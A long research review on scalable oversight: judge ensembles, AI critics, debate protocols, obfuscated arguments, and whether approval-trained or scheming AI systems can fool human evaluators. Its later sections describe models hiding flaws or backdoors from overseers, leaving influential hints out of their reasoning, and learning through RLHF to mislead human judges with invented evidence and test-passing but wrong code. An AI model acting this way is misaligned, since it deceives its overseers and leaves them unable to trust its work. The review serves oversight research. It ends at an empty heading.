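Saad-Falcon and colleagues built a system called Weaver to find out whether several unreliable judges can be combined into a good one. Llama 3.3 70B answered each question 100 times, and 33 other models scored every answer. Most of the 33 were judges or reward models with 7 to 72 billion parameters.

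Averaging the scores worked badly because some judges were much better than others. Weaver gives more weight to the judges it estimates to be more accurate. It bases these estimates mainly on how often the judges agree, since two accurate judges agree often, while a judge that guesses at random agrees with the rest only by chance. It also uses a handful of labelled examples to estimate how often answers are right.

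The table gives the percentage of questions for which each method chose a right answer.

| Method | MATH500 (maths) | GPQA Diamond (science) | MMLU College (exams) | MMLU Pro (exams) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First answer | 78.0 | 42.9 | 82.6 | 69.9 |
| Llama judges its own 100 answers | 78.1 | 43.1 | 82.0 | 69.5 |
| Majority vote | 83.0 | 47.4 | 84.1 | 74.4 |
| Weaver | 93.4 | 72.1 | 94.9 | 90.2 |
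| Perfect judge | 98.6 | 81.0 | 96.0 | 92.0 |

Judging its own answers didn't help Llama, as Lu and colleagues' results would suggest. Weaver averaged 87.7%, compared with 91.9% for a perfect judge and 72.2% for majority voting. It slightly beat o3-mini, an OpenAI reasoning model from early 2025, which averaged 86.7% with a single answer per question.

These results are the best evidence here that imperfect judges can supervise a model well, but they should be discounted somewhat. Three of the four tests are multiple choice, so a judge that can answer the question itself can pick the right option without assessing Llama's reasoning. Some of the judges were also as large as Llama, though Weaver still beat majority voting by about 13 points in a second experiment with a smaller Llama and no judge larger than it. Saad-Falcon and colleagues also tried grouping questions by the ratio of right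 to wrong answers Llama had given. If they used the answer key to calculate that ratio, any benefit from grouping depended on information a real user wouldn't have.

Weaver also assumes that the judges' mistakes are unrelated once the true answer is known. When judges make the same mistakes, Weaver counts their agreement as evidence of accuracy and gives them more weight. Adding judges helped less and less, which Saad-Falcon and colleagues attribute partly to shared biases on hard questions. Weaver also did poorly on a very difficult maths test, where few of Llama's answers were right.

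Davidson and colleagues found that even rival companies' models share mistakes. OpenAI's and Google's models each got more than 90% of the stock prices they were asked about right, but they were wrong on the same ones more than twice as often as chance would predict. Checking one model's answers with the other still has some value. If each model were wrong 10% of the time, and they were wrong together at twice the chance rate, the second would repeat a fifth of the first one's mistakes and could expose the other four-fifths.

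Cunningham predicts that authors will start attaching checklists to their documents to show that Claude, Gemini and GPT have each verified the facts and the logic. Approval from all three would be better than approval from one, but less reassuring than three independent checks, because the models share some mistakes. These experiments also all involve honest mistakes, whereas a model trying to get past its judges would look for errors that its judges share.

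### Whether AI improves fastest at what people can check

Wei has proposed a "verifier's law," which says that the ease of training an AI system to do a task is "proportional to how verifiable the task is." He considers a task verifiable if people agree on what a good solution is, a solution takes only seconds to check, and many solutions can be checked at once. The check should also track quality closely and rank solutions, so that a slightly better attempt earns a slightly higher reward. He expects AI to solve every solvable problem with all five properties within a few years. The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy similarly claims that verifiability is now the best predictor of what AI can learn to do.

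The mechanism is plausible because a quick, accurate check lets a model learn from many more attempts. Wei's example is AlphaEvolve, a Google system for problems such as packing hexagons as tightly as possible. It proposes solutions, scores them automatically and builds on the best.

His other evidence is weaker. He points out that AI has solved most proposed benchmarks, and that most of these are easy to check. But he also says that a hard-to-check benchmark would struggle to become popular. The popular benchmarks therefore include very few hard-to-check tasks, so they can't show whether AI improves more slowly at them.

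RLHF is a partial exception to the law. Nobody has an automatic test for whether an answer is helpful, but a reward model makes checking fast and cheap, though less accurate. Developers can therefore train models on tasks that are hard to check by using a substitute for the real check, but the quality of the substitute limits the quality of the result.

More recent evidence comes from research mathematics written in ordinary prose, which no proof checker can verify directly. *Early Discoveries of Algorithm II* (Kulkarni, 2026) describes a system in which some AI agents devise algorithms and write proofs while others review them for gaps and for claims that aren't new. The system produced several new results about private data release and clustering. It also found a flaw in a proof published in 2020, with a three-item counterexample.

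This shows that AI systems can do useful work without an automatic check, and can sometimes find mistakes that human reviewers missed. But Kulkarni chose these case studies from his own system, and he does not report how many faulty proofs the AI reviewers let through. He says their approval, like human peer review, does not guarantee that a proof is correct. The counterexample requires the least trust in the reviewers, because a person can check three items by hand.

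Testing the law properly would mean training models on tasks that are equally difficult but differ in how easy they are to check. Even then, researchers would have trouble measuring progress on the tasks that are hard to check. If a model seemed not to improve, it might have failed to learn, or the researchers might have missed its progress.

Wei adds that people can make a task easier to check by doing some of the work in advance, such as writing good tests for a program. A company could write automated tests for parts of a safety proposal, such as whether the code runs and whether the method works on small models. If Wei is right, AI systems trained against those tests would quickly get better at passing them. They would improve more slowly, if at all, at designing methods that keep working on a much more powerful system, something the company can't test in advance.

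## Recognising a flaw and certifying that there is none

The company can't test a safety method on a system it hasn't built, but it can use another AI system to look for flaws in the proposal. If the critic flags a line of the training code as mixing test data into the training data, the researcher can open the file and check.

Those on Christiano's side build their main reply to the sceptics on cases like this. They accept that flaws may be very hard to find, but claim that a flaw is easy to confirm once someone has pointed it out, and that AI critics can point flaws out. People with such critics could therefore judge work they couldn't judge alone.

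### A flaw that someone has pointed out

The fullest exchange on this argument is in the comments on *Verification Is Not Easier Than Generation In General*, where the main example is a security hole in a program. A sceptic claimed that it is easier to write secure software than to verify that software is secure. A defender of the premise agreed, at least for arbitrary software. An attacker can put all their effort into hiding one hole, while a reviewer has to check every place where a hole could be. But a reviewer who is told where the hole is can usually confirm it quickly. The defender thought that confirming reported holes was the task that mattered for delegating work to AI, because people would have AI systems helping them oversee that work.

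Sometimes the judge doesn't need to understand the criticism. If Alice says that a program has a security hole and nobody can follow her reasoning, she can prove it by exploiting the hole. The researcher can ask for a similar demonstration when the alleged flaw is in the code, but not when the objection is that the method will stop working on a much more capable system.

The defender had also looked at the Underhanded C Contest, in which programmers write innocent-looking code that secretly does something malicious. In the entries the defender had seen, lay people could recognise the attack fairly quickly once someone pointed it out, and the defender asked for examples that took a lot of time or expertise to recognise. These entries are decent evidence, since the contestants were trying to fool a careful reader. But they are short, and a trick that the judges could not follow would be unlikely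 to win.

A critic's false alarms also take time to check. The maintainers of curl have to examine six or seven security reports for each real vulnerability. Dismissing a false report can take longer than confirming a true one, because a failed attempt to reproduce a bug doesn't show that the bug isn't there. One commenter could not write tests that confirmed certain bug fixes, even knowing exactly what the bugs were.

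In his talk *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks*, Leike sorted tasks into levels by how much help the judge needs. People can judge level-one work without help. For level-two work they need an assistant, but they can check the assistant's output themselves, as when a model reports a bug. For level three, they also need help to check the assistant. If it takes a complicated test to prove that a bug exists, for example, the test may have bugs of its own. Supervision at level two would give people all the alignment research that is free of flaws they could confirm once pointed out, and Leike thought that would get them very far. He was less confident about the higher levels, where it is hard to know when to trust the assistant. A model might also learn to recognise tasks that its trainers couldn't check, and training would then not constrain its behaviour on them.

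The sceptic and the defender also disagreed about how many flaws a judge must catch. The sceptic said that reviewing a scientific paper is easier than writing one only because reviewers are allowed to miss things, and that almost nobody would feel competent to review if missing a problem carried a death sentence. The defender replied that nobody would be competent to write papers either if including an error carried a death sentence. For fraud, the defender claimed only that overseers have a meaningful chance of catching it, and considered that enough for delegating to AI. That may well be enough when the overseer gets many attempts and can undo the damage, but not for a single decision about how to train a much more powerful system.

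### When the critics run out of objections

Another commenter asked the defender what would happen after the critic had reported a problem and people had fixed it. They would keep asking the critic and fixing what it found until it had nothing left to report, and would then have to decide whether to believe that the work was sound. The researcher can check an objection by looking at the place it refers to, but checking the critic's statement that nothing is missing means searching the whole proposal, which is the co-NP problem again.

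The same commenter pointed out that two problems can each be easy to fix but very hard to fix together. A test for a disease can avoid false positives by calling everybody healthy, or avoid false negatives by calling everybody ill. Avoiding both is much harder. A critic could keep reporting true and easily confirmed flaws in such a design, but each repair would only replace one flaw with the other.

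Suppose a proposal has ten flaws and the critic has an 80% chance of finding each one. It has an 11% chance of finding all ten on the first pass. If further passes are independent, the chance that no flaw is left rises to 66% after two passes and 92% after three. But if the critic cannot recognise one of the ten, that chance stays at zero however many passes it makes. The researcher can't tell these situations apart, because in both she sees fewer objections each time and finally none.

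The base rate matters here as well. In the batch of 1,000 safety proposals with 50 good ones, suppose the critics expose a fatal flaw in 95% of the bad proposals and never persuade the judge to reject a good one. She still approves about 48 bad proposals along with the 50 good ones, so only about half of the proposals she approves are good.

One way to estimate how many flaws the critics have missed is a method that software engineers borrowed from ecologists, who use it to count animals. Suppose one critic finds eight flaws, another finds six, and four are on both lists. The second critic found half of the flaws the first one found, so it probably found about half of all the flaws, which suggests a total of 12. The two lists contain ten different flaws, so about two remain. However, the estimate assumes that the critics work independently. If they tend to notice the same flaws, their lists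 overlap too much and the estimate is too low. Models from rival companies do share mistakes, so this is a serious weakness.

Leike described a second way in his talk and recommended it as the one idea to take away. Researchers take a real request and a model's answer, then make a second version of the answer with a subtle flaw added. They randomly show each evaluator one of the two versions, with or without AI help, and measure how often the evaluator finds the flaw. Because the researchers planted the flaw, they know it is there even if the evaluators could never have established that themselves. A listener objected that the AI assistant might detect signs of tampering instead of the flaw, and Leike agreed that removing such clues could be difficult. The experiment also doesn't measure how well evaluators find kinds of flaw that nobody thought to plant.

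A formal proof can rule out a whole class of flaws, which neither critics nor tests can do. *AI Coding Benchmarks Need Proofs, Not Just Tests* therefore argues for judging AI-written code by proofs. But a proof covers only the components and properties that its authors chose. In *Who Watches the Watchers*, a programmer set a Claude agent to attack lean-zip, a compression program with a proof that decompressing a compressed file restores the original if the original is under a gigabyte. The agent ran the program more than 105 million times over a weekend and found no memory flaws in the proved code. It did find a memory flaw in the underlying runtime software that affected every version of the programming language Lean up to then. It also found a way to disable lean-zip's archive reader, which nobody had verified.

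Hardware can undermine a proof too. Modern processors save time by guessing which instructions will come next and running them early, which can expose secret data. UW PLSE's *When is a Verified Program Secure?* (2026) explains that this behaviour depends on the machine as well as the program, so a proof about the program alone can't show that the secrets are safe. A critic that knows about processors could raise this objection, and the person reading the proof would probably understand it, though she would have been much less likely to think of it herself.

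### Objections the judge can't follow

The critic argument also depends on the judge recognising a true objection when she hears one. The sceptic in the 2022 thread doubted that she would, and cited jury trials as indirect evidence. Juries are notoriously unreliable, the sceptic wrote, so there must be cases where one lawyer points out a real problem in the other's argument and an ordinary person can't verify it. It would be a large jump to assume that cleverer people never face the same difficulty with harder arguments.

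Another participant replied that juries could be unreliable because courts explain the criteria badly, because jurors ignore the criteria, or because jurors try to apply them and fail. Only the last reason supports the sceptic, and the participant guessed that it was the least important. To support the sceptic, juries would also have to be unreliable at judging the arguments they heard, because a jury that never heard the decisive fact did not fail to recognise it.

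The reply is convincing within its limits, and the evidence on juries is less bleak than the sceptic suggested. For *The American Jury* (1966), Harry Kalven and Hans Zeisel asked judges in about 3,500 American criminal trials what verdict they would have given. The judge and jury agreed in roughly 78% of cases, and when they disagreed the jury was usually more lenient. However, agreement doesn't show that either was right, so we can learn little from juries about how often people fail to recognise a valid objection.

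The sceptic also argued that people would rarely notice a flaw that is hard to verify, and would have trouble verifying it even if someone showed it to them. The defender's failure to find examples is therefore weak evidence that such flaws are rare. Suppose the chance that people would have noticed an example by now is 10% if such flaws are common and 1% if they are rare. Someone who began with even odds and has seen no examples should still think there is a 48% chance that they are common.

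The defender answered that people can look for less extreme cases. They can check whether some flaws take an hour to recognise and others ten or a hundred, or whether some take great expertise. They can test whether anyone can construct a flaw that others can't recognise, and they can use fields where the truth eventually comes out, such as software security. This is a good answer because flaws that nobody can recognise would probably be the extreme end of a range, and people should be able to see the rest of it. It also makes the dispute one that experiments could settle.

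### Long arguments with one hidden mistake

The best-developed method of using AI critics is debate, which Geoffrey Irving, Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed in *AI safety via debate* (2018). Two AI systems defend different answers to a question and attack each other's case, and a human judge picks the winner. Developers train the systems to win, hoping that a lie will be harder to defend than to refute, so that honesty becomes the best strategy. In the talk *Adversarial Scalable Oversight for Truthfulness*, Sam Bowman, who was working on debate at Anthropic, said the aim was to make sure that people fully understand why an answer is correct before they rely on it.

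Beth Barnes, then at OpenAI, and Christiano tested debate on physics problems, with people as both debaters and judges. *Debate update* (2020) reports that many of the judges they first hired online were inattentive or reasoned badly. Barnes and Christiano then accepted only people who answered all five critical-reasoning questions correctly and got at least one easy physics problem wrong, so that the judges would be careful but unable to solve the problems themselves.

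Dishonest debaters found many tricks, and Barnes and Christiano changed the rules to stop them. For example, to prevent a debater from exploiting an ambiguous statement, they let the opponent question a teammate who had seen the debate only up to that statement. (With AI debaters, the opponent could question a saved copy.) But they had no remedy for obfuscated arguments, which are long arguments for a false conclusion that contain a mistake neither debater can find.

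A simplified version of one of their examples uses RSA-2048, a published 617-digit number. A quick test shows that it is the product of smaller numbers, but nobody knows which ones. A dishonest debater claims that it is prime. The debater divides the possible factors up to its square root into a million ranges and claims, range by range, that none of them contains a factor. RSA-2048 is the product of two primes, one of them below the square root, so exactly one of the million claims is false. The honest debater knows this, but neither debater can tell which claim it is without factoring the number. Even if a judge could somehow check 1,000 of the ranges, the chance of finding the false claim would be only one in 1,000.

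The honest debater can insist that there must be a mistake somewhere, but a dishonest debater can say the same about a long argument that is sound. In both cases, the judge hears one debater say the argument is very probably fine and the other say it contains an error they can't find. If she checks a few steps, they will almost certainly be correct either way. Barnes and Christiano didn't expect the RSA example itself to defeat debate, because the honest debater might convince the judge that factoring is much harder than the quick test. They were more worried that they could build obfuscated arguments for all the physics questions they had been studying, with no obvious feature to distinguish them from sound ones.

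To defend a false claim F, the debater picks a related claim A that has about even odds of being true, then argues for "A" and "if A, then F". Exactly one of these is false. If A is false, the first is false and the second is true, because logic counts an "if" statement as true when its condition is false. If A is true, the second is false, because F is false. The debater can then split each of the two claims further. To defend a claim X, the debater picks a new claim B with even odds and argues for "if B, then X" and "if not B, then X". If X is true, both are true. If X is false, exactly one is false, and which one depends on B. However often the debater repeats this, exactly one step is false. Ten rounds of splitting produce 1,024 steps, and someone who is equally unsure about all the claims the debater picked has no reason to check one step before another.

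This matters more because honest arguments can be long. An expert often reaches a conclusion using concepts and instincts learned from many examples, and has to replace them with a long chain of small steps before a lay judge can check it. In one pair of honest physics arguments, each had about 30 steps when less than half of it had been written out. If a conclusion needs 60 independent steps and the judge is 99% sure of each, she should be only about 55% sure of the conclusion.

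*Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* (2024) describes the difficulty in terms of computation. A line of reasoning short enough for an AI system to check may become too long for the system to write down if a human has to understand every step. If the length is squared, for instance, a million steps become a trillion.

Theory had suggested that debate could settle any question in PSPACE, the large class that interactive proofs cover, but that result assumes debaters with unlimited computing power. Barnes and Christiano concluded that with realistic debaters, people can essentially trust only conclusions that the debaters have the resources to verify. The supporting argument must either be short enough for someone to find a single mistake, or be a longer one that would survive a few mistakes. For example, if at least 5% of an argument's steps must be wrong before its conclusion fails,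 checking 100 random steps has a 99% chance of exposing a bad argument, however long it is. Barnes and Christiano believed that many important decisions have no supporting argument of either kind.

Some knowledge comes from patterns in data and may have no step-by-step justification. In an interview with Filan (2021), Barnes discussed imitative generalisation, a way to supplement debate. In this method, AI systems search for background knowledge that people can read and use to make good predictions, and people judge that knowledge instead of an argument for each answer.

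### What later protocols repair

Jonah Brown-Cohen, Irving and Georgios Piliouras proposed a first fix in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (2023). In their protocol, an honest debater needs only a realistic amount of computing power, even against an opponent with vastly more. But the honest debater must be able to carry out all the reasoning in steps that people can judge, and the obfuscated arguments that worried Barnes and Christiano arise when it can't.

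*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025) goes further and changes what the honest side has to do. One debater, the prover, breaks the question into smaller claims. The other, the estimator, gives a probability that each claim is true and doesn't have to name the false one. In the RSA example, the estimator could give every range a 99.9999% chance of containing no factor, which is the right probability for someone who knows that one of the million claims is false but not which one. The prover can gain only by showing that some of these probabilities are wrong. A dishonest prover who also doesn't know where the factor is can't do that, so it no longer benefits from a mistake that neither side can locate.

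The guarantee assumes that the true answer has a stable argument, which an honest prover needs to win. An argument is stable if its conclusion doesn't change much when the probabilities of its steps change slightly. Suppose a sound argument has a million steps and needs all of them. If the estimator treats the steps as independent and lowers the probability of each from 100% to 99.9999%, the chance that they all hold falls to about 37%. An honest prover with no more stable argument loses even though the answer is right.

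The protocol therefore deals with obfuscated arguments partly by giving up on fragile honest ones. This is a sensible trade for the researcher, who loses some good proposals but is protected from false acceptances. How many she loses depends on how many true claims about AI safety have stable arguments, which nobody knows. The theorem also relies on people judging the smallest claims correctly and on training that teaches the systems to play well.

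### Experiments with AI critics

*Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (2022), by William Saunders and colleagues at OpenAI, reported the first large test of AI critics. The researchers trained a language model to criticise summaries of short texts and gave its criticisms to some of the people evaluating the summaries. Models wrote some of the summaries and people wrote the rest, including some deliberately misleading ones. Evaluators who had the criticisms found about 50% more flaws than those who didn't.

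In *Why I'm optimistic about our alignment approach*, Leike called this result surprisingly strong, because the model was not superhuman and the task was not hard for people. He suggested that the evaluators may not have been very careful, or that fairly weak models are already good at noticing random flaws. If the evaluators were careless, the critics may have saved them effort without showing them any flaws they couldn't have found themselves. The study counted the flaws people found, which does not establish how many they missed.

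Saunders and colleagues also measured whether the model mentioned the flaws it could detect. They trained it to predict whether people would find a flaw in an answer, then compared these predictions with how well its written criticisms exposed the flaws. If the predictions are better, the model has information that its criticisms don't give the judge. Leike described the gap between the two as surprisingly small, and his team had since struggled to produce a clear example of it, even with a set of programs made for the purpose. But he worried that the gap did not shrink in larger models.

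Later models also leave out things that affect their answers. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic added hints to questions and examined the cases where a hint changed the model's answer. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in its written reasoning in only 25% of these cases, and DeepSeek R1 in 39%. The models weren't criticising anyone's work, and a model trained as a critic might disclose more. But the judge can't assume that a model will mention every relevant thing it has noticed.

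OpenAI repeated the exercise with code in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (Nat McAleese and colleagues, 2024). Contractors inserted bugs into programs ChatGPT had written, and the researchers trained a model called CriticGPT to find them. It caught more bugs than the people OpenAI paid to review code. For mistakes ChatGPT had made on its own, evaluators preferred model-written criticisms to human ones 63% of the time. CriticGPT also reported bugs that didn't exist. People working with it caught about as many bugs as the model alone and reported fewer false ones. We would expect this from the critic argument if people can tell real flaws from false ones.

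### Experiments with debate

Early experiments on debate found no benefit. Alicia Parrish and colleagues (2022) asked people questions about long passages they had not read in full, and showed them written arguments for a right answer and a wrong one. The arguments did not make people more accurate, although well-chosen extracts from the passages did. A second study added counter-arguments, with the same result.

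Judges did better with longer debates. For *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023), Julian Michael and colleagues had people who had read a story argue about it in front of judges who hadn't. The judges chose the right answer 84% of the time, compared with 74% when they questioned a single expert who defended the wrong answer half the time. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024), Akbir Khan and colleagues used language models as the debaters. Human judges were right 88% of the time, up from 60% for those who saw only the question and the possible answers. When weaker models were the judges, accuracy rose from 48% to 76%.

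In both studies, the judges lacked information that the debaters had and could quote. Khan and colleagues gave the judges a tool that marked which quotations came from the story. The researcher, by contrast, can read the whole proposal but lacks the ability to assess it. In *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (2024), Zachary Kenton and colleagues at Google DeepMind included tasks like hers, where the judge had the same information as the debaters. Debate always beat a single adviser who might be arguing for either answer. It also beat a weak judge answering alone when the judge couldn't see the text, but the results were mixed when the judge and debaters had the same information.

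These experiments also test selection more than certification. The judge chooses between answers and knows that one of them is right, so guessing between two answers is correct half the time. When the researcher has only flawed proposals, a debate about which is better can still lead her to choose a bad one, even if the arguments are good.

Results from 2025 are also mixed. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Salman Rahman and colleagues had people judge disputed factual claims about COVID-19 after hearing from either two opposing AI advisers or one. Debate improved accuracy by about 10% overall, and it helped people who began with sceptical views as well as those who began with mainstream ones. But *Confirmation Bias*, by Gabriel Recchia and colleagues, found no overall advantage for the simple forms of assistance it tested on people who had been told that a model was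 usually but not always right. Arguments for both answers did help when the model was wrong. In a second study, people who did their own online research became more confident in the model's answers, even incorrect ones. Recchia and colleagues also reanalysed earlier, more encouraging data and concluded that some of the benefit had probably come from people knowing things the models didn't, an advantage that shrinks as models improve.

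*Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (2025), by Joshua Engels and colleagues, may report the experiment closest to the researcher's situation. Weaker models tried to oversee stronger ones in several games, and the researchers estimated how often the overseer would succeed if it were 400 points behind on a general rating of model ability. A chess player rated 400 points below an opponent would expect to score about 9%. The estimated success rate was 52% in debates, where the weaker model argued for the truth before a judge, but only 10% when it had to find a backdoor that the stronger model had hidden in code. A critic about as capable as the stronger model would presumably find more of the backdoors, but people would then depend on a critic that they might not be able to check either.

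## Work produced to win approval

Most of the evidence that judging is easier than doing comes from work by people who wanted to get it right. For example, a mediocre computer scientist can recognise an important idea in a paper whose author was trying to find one. Most of the models in the experiments on judging also made unintentional mistakes. An advanced AI system may instead write a safety proposal to win approval, and the judge's record with ordinary work would then be a poor guide to how well she will judge it.

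### Three kinds of generator

An honest author tries to do the task well, and her mistakes have little to do with what her reviewer tends to notice. A reviewer who usually catches nine in ten mistakes will probably catch about nine in ten of hers.

A system trained on approval learns to produce whatever its judges rate highly, and it can mislead them without intending to. Suppose the judges notice arithmetic errors but not missing control groups. Training on their ratings will make arithmetic errors rarer. It won't change how often control groups are missing, unless results look more impressive without them, in which case more studies will lack them. The judges will find fewer mistakes over time, partly because the work has improved and partly because they can't see the mistakes that remain.

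A scheming system deceives its overseers to pursue its own aims. It can do excellent work on everything it expects them to check, so a long record of good work is weak evidence that the next piece is safe. It could also hide a flaw in training code so well that a careful reviewer would miss it. In *Can we safely automate alignment research*, Carlsmith treats scheming and the difficulty of evaluating the research as separate obstacles, and a company could face either one without the other.

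Several people raised this objection in 2022, after Christiano listed fields where verifying is easier than generating. One wrote that nobody can generalise from natural examples to adversarial ones. Another expected that in espionage, hacking, fraud and corruption, verifying would be at least as hard as doing the thing yourself. Christiano answered that someone who tries as hard as possible to make AI computer chips that people will think are useful will typically end up making useful chips. Making chips that only seem useful is also possible, he wrote, but apparently much harder.

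This is a good reason to worry less about approval-trained systems than about schemers, at least in chipmaking, where buyers run programs on a chip and soon find out whether it works. If buyers had to approve a design without ever switching a chip on, a convincing design might well be easier to make than a useful one. The researcher has to approve the safety proposal in roughly that way.

Leike conceded in *Why I'm optimistic about our alignment approach* that work designed to mislead may be much harder to judge, though perhaps still easier to judge than to produce. He gave the example of programs that play the board game go better than any person but lose to simple tricks. Such a program has beaten strong opponents many times, but those opponents were trying to play well, not to find its blind spots.

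He also argued that if alignment research were no easier to judge than to do, human researchers would be in trouble too, because anyone who solved the problem couldn't convince the others. A participant in the discussion of *A minimal viable product for alignment* had already answered a similar argument. Human proposals may contain honest mistakes, the participant argued, but nobody has selected them for looking secure while being insecure. Readers rely on the author's good intentions even when they couldn't tell a safe proposal from an unsafe one.

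### The counting argument

The same discussion opened with an objection based on Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops tracking what it was meant to measure once someone optimises hard for it. A critic wrote that developers who optimise for alignment strategies that look promising to a human reviewer automatically reward strategies that fool the reviewer.

The critic defended this with a counting argument. Among all possible ten-page documents, some would look like good alignment proposals to a human evaluator, and some of those really would be good. But being good is an additional, complicated condition, and in a space this large, every such condition makes the number of documents exponentially smaller. The critic concluded that almost all the convincing proposals are bad, and added that giving the evaluator some help would make little difference to the argument.

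Another participant illustrated this with numbers. There are 2¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ strings of 10,000 bits, of which perhaps 2¹⁰⁰⁰ are coherent English. Suppose 2²⁰⁰ of those are proposals that look promising to a human reviewer and 2¹⁰⁰ are correct. A system that picks a promising proposal at random has one chance in 2¹⁰⁰, or about one in 10³⁰, of picking a correct one. Finding a correct one reliably takes 100 bits of selection, the equivalent of halving the field 100 times. Those bits can't come from how the proposals look, because all 2²⁰⁰ already look promising.

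A participant who was asked whether the 2²⁰⁰ proposals would survive real scrutiny guessed that fewer would remain persuasive the longer the reviewer spent on them. There might be 2³⁰⁰ persuasive proposals in a training loop, 2²⁵⁰ after Christiano had thought about them for a day, 2²⁰⁰ after a month and 2¹⁵⁰ after five years. On these figures, five years of review would eliminate all but one in 2¹⁵⁰ of the proposals that had passed in training, but a randomly chosen survivor would still have only a 1 in 2⁵⁰ chance of being correct.

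Christiano replied that the argument would also imply that when a person tries to write something that looks like good alignment work, the result will almost always be persuasive but bad. He thought that was "kind of true and kind of not true." He suggested imagining that the work came from sociopathic humans, which he expected to give much better estimates than counting documents.

He also thought the answer depended on the length of the evaluation. In a short one, fooling the judge is obviously easier than doing good work. In a long one, where equally well-informed critics point out flaws, he thought it quickly becomes easier to do the work well, though this depends on the kind of work.

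The reply was that someone who writes an alignment proposal can observe the thinking that produced it, and can trust that process as well as the output. If she explains her thinking clearly, an informed audience can partly share this advantage, because a whole train of thought is harder for a person to fake than a conclusion. An AI system probably thinks very differently from people, so faking reasoning that people can follow might be easier for it than actually reasoning that way.

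Christiano's last objection was that the counting argument implies evaluation is no easier than generation until the judge is basically perfect, however much she improves before then. He considered this obviously wrong. His opponent agreed that this was a crux of their disagreement, and the exchange ended there.

Christiano seems right that counting alone settles very little. Far more programs pass two simple tests than correctly solve the problem, yet a programmer trying to pass the tests often solves the problem because that is the easiest way she knows to pass them. Similarly, nobody writes proposals by choosing at random among persuasive documents. In the batch of 1,000 proposals, 50 are good, or one in 20, so the process that wrote them has already supplied all but about four of the missing bits.

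Optimists still have to explain what would justify further confidence in a proposal that is already convincing. That confidence has to come from knowing something about how the system produced the proposal, and training a system to win approval changes how it produces proposals.

### What training does to the thousand proposals

The judge in that example accepted 90% of the good proposals and 10% of the bad ones. Suppose developers train the system on her verdicts, and it learns what she overlooks, so she now accepts 50% of the bad ones. She still accepts 45 good proposals, but also 475 bad ones. The share of her approvals that are good falls from 32% to about 9%.

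Her approval multiplies the odds that a proposal is good by *t*/*f*, where *t* is the rate at which she accepts good proposals and *f* is the rate at which she accepts bad ones. This ratio falls from 9 before training to 1.8 afterwards. If it falls to 1, her approval carries no information about whether a proposal is good.

Training on her verdicts may also teach the system to write better proposals, which could make up for the damage. The batch would need about 208 good proposals instead of 50 to bring the share back to 32%. Whether this training makes her approvals more or less reliable therefore depends on how much it improves the proposals compared with how much better it makes the system at hiding their flaws.

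The risk also grows with the amount of optimisation. Suppose one draft in a hundred contains a mistake that makes it look better than any sound draft. If developers keep the best-looking of ten drafts, they have about a 10% chance of keeping one with such a mistake, and if they keep the best-looking of 1,000, they are almost certain to. Leike accepted that developers can over-optimise any measure of alignment research and end up with work that looks compelling but is fundamentally flawed, though he expected some measures to be useful for a while before that happens. In this example, choosing from ten drafts may be safe enough even though choosing from 1,000 is not.

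### An experiment with human judges

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested whether ordinary training for human approval makes people worse at judging a model's work. They used two small open models, one that answered questions about stories and argued for its answers, and one that wrote short programs.

For the questions, Wen and colleagues tried two reward models. One was trained on people's ratings of arguments about such stories, and the other on general preferences from Chatbot Arena, a site where users compare answers from two models. For the programs, they rewarded passing the two simplest tests, because human evaluators in a pilot study had mostly relied on a few simple tests of their own. People then judged answers from before and after training without knowing which were which. They had three minutes for each question and ten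 for each program.

| Task and reward | Rise in share of answers approved | Wrong verdicts, before and after | Wrong answers approved, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, reward from ratings of arguments | 6.0 points | 42.9%, 58.5% | 41.0%, 65.1% |
| Questions, reward from general preferences | 9.4 points | 40.8%, 48.2% | 46.7%, 70.2% |
| Programs, reward for two simple tests | 14.3 points | 31.3%, 45.7% | 29.6%, 47.9% |

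The models' actual accuracy barely changed. The evaluators spent at least as long on the trained models' work and wrote slightly more tests for the programs, so carelessness does not explain the result. The trained question-answering model invented more convincing evidence and contradicted itself less. The trained programming model wrote code that was harder to read but passed the evaluators' own tests. In one case, its program passed 27% of the full set of tests but every test the evaluator wrote. The untrained model's program for the same problem passed 58% of the full set but often failed the evaluator's first test.

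Wen and colleagues also tried a probe, a method that looks for signs of misbehaviour in a model's internal activity. It had worked almost perfectly on a model that researchers deliberately trained to write flawed code, but it did no better than chance on the model trained to win approval. A tool for catching planted deception may therefore not work on a model that learned to mislead without anyone intending it.

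These figures deserve much less weight. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF'*, examined the code and found that it cut the stories off so early in training that about 86 to 88% of them no longer contained the answer. The reward models were not given the stories. So the question-answering model could not learn to answer correctly, and the reward models could not detect whether its answers were correct. When Chandna and colleagues reran the original setup, their trained models picked the same option, A or B, about 98% of the time.

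They then repeated the general-preference experiment with a newer model, the full stories and a few other changes. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training. They did not repeat the human part of the study, so they did not measure whether people approved more of the remaining wrong answers.

Wen's team replied in a forum version of the critique, *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*. They argued that cutting off long texts is common outside the best-funded companies, and that they had withheld the stories from the reward model to imitate people who don't have time to check a long source. A commenter was unconvinced because the original paper had presented the setup as standard practice.

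The critics have the stronger argument about normal training on stories. But the dispute also shows how much depends on whether the reward can track the truth. Learning to be right was a good way to earn the reward when the whole story was available, but the original model learned to sound right when it wasn't. The researcher's position with the safety proposal may be closer to the second case, because she has no answer key and can't observe the system the proposal is meant to make safe.

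But missing information does not always reproduce the original result. When Chandna and colleagues restored the cuts but kept the newer model, accuracy stayed close to chance and did not fall. They concluded that there was no reward hacking, which they defined as rising reward with falling accuracy. A model that became more persuasive but no less accurate would not meet that definition. They also found flaws in the programming experiment, where training had cut off about a third of the problem descriptions, but they would be somewhat surprised if these flaws explained most of the effect.

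### Flattery and cheating since 2025

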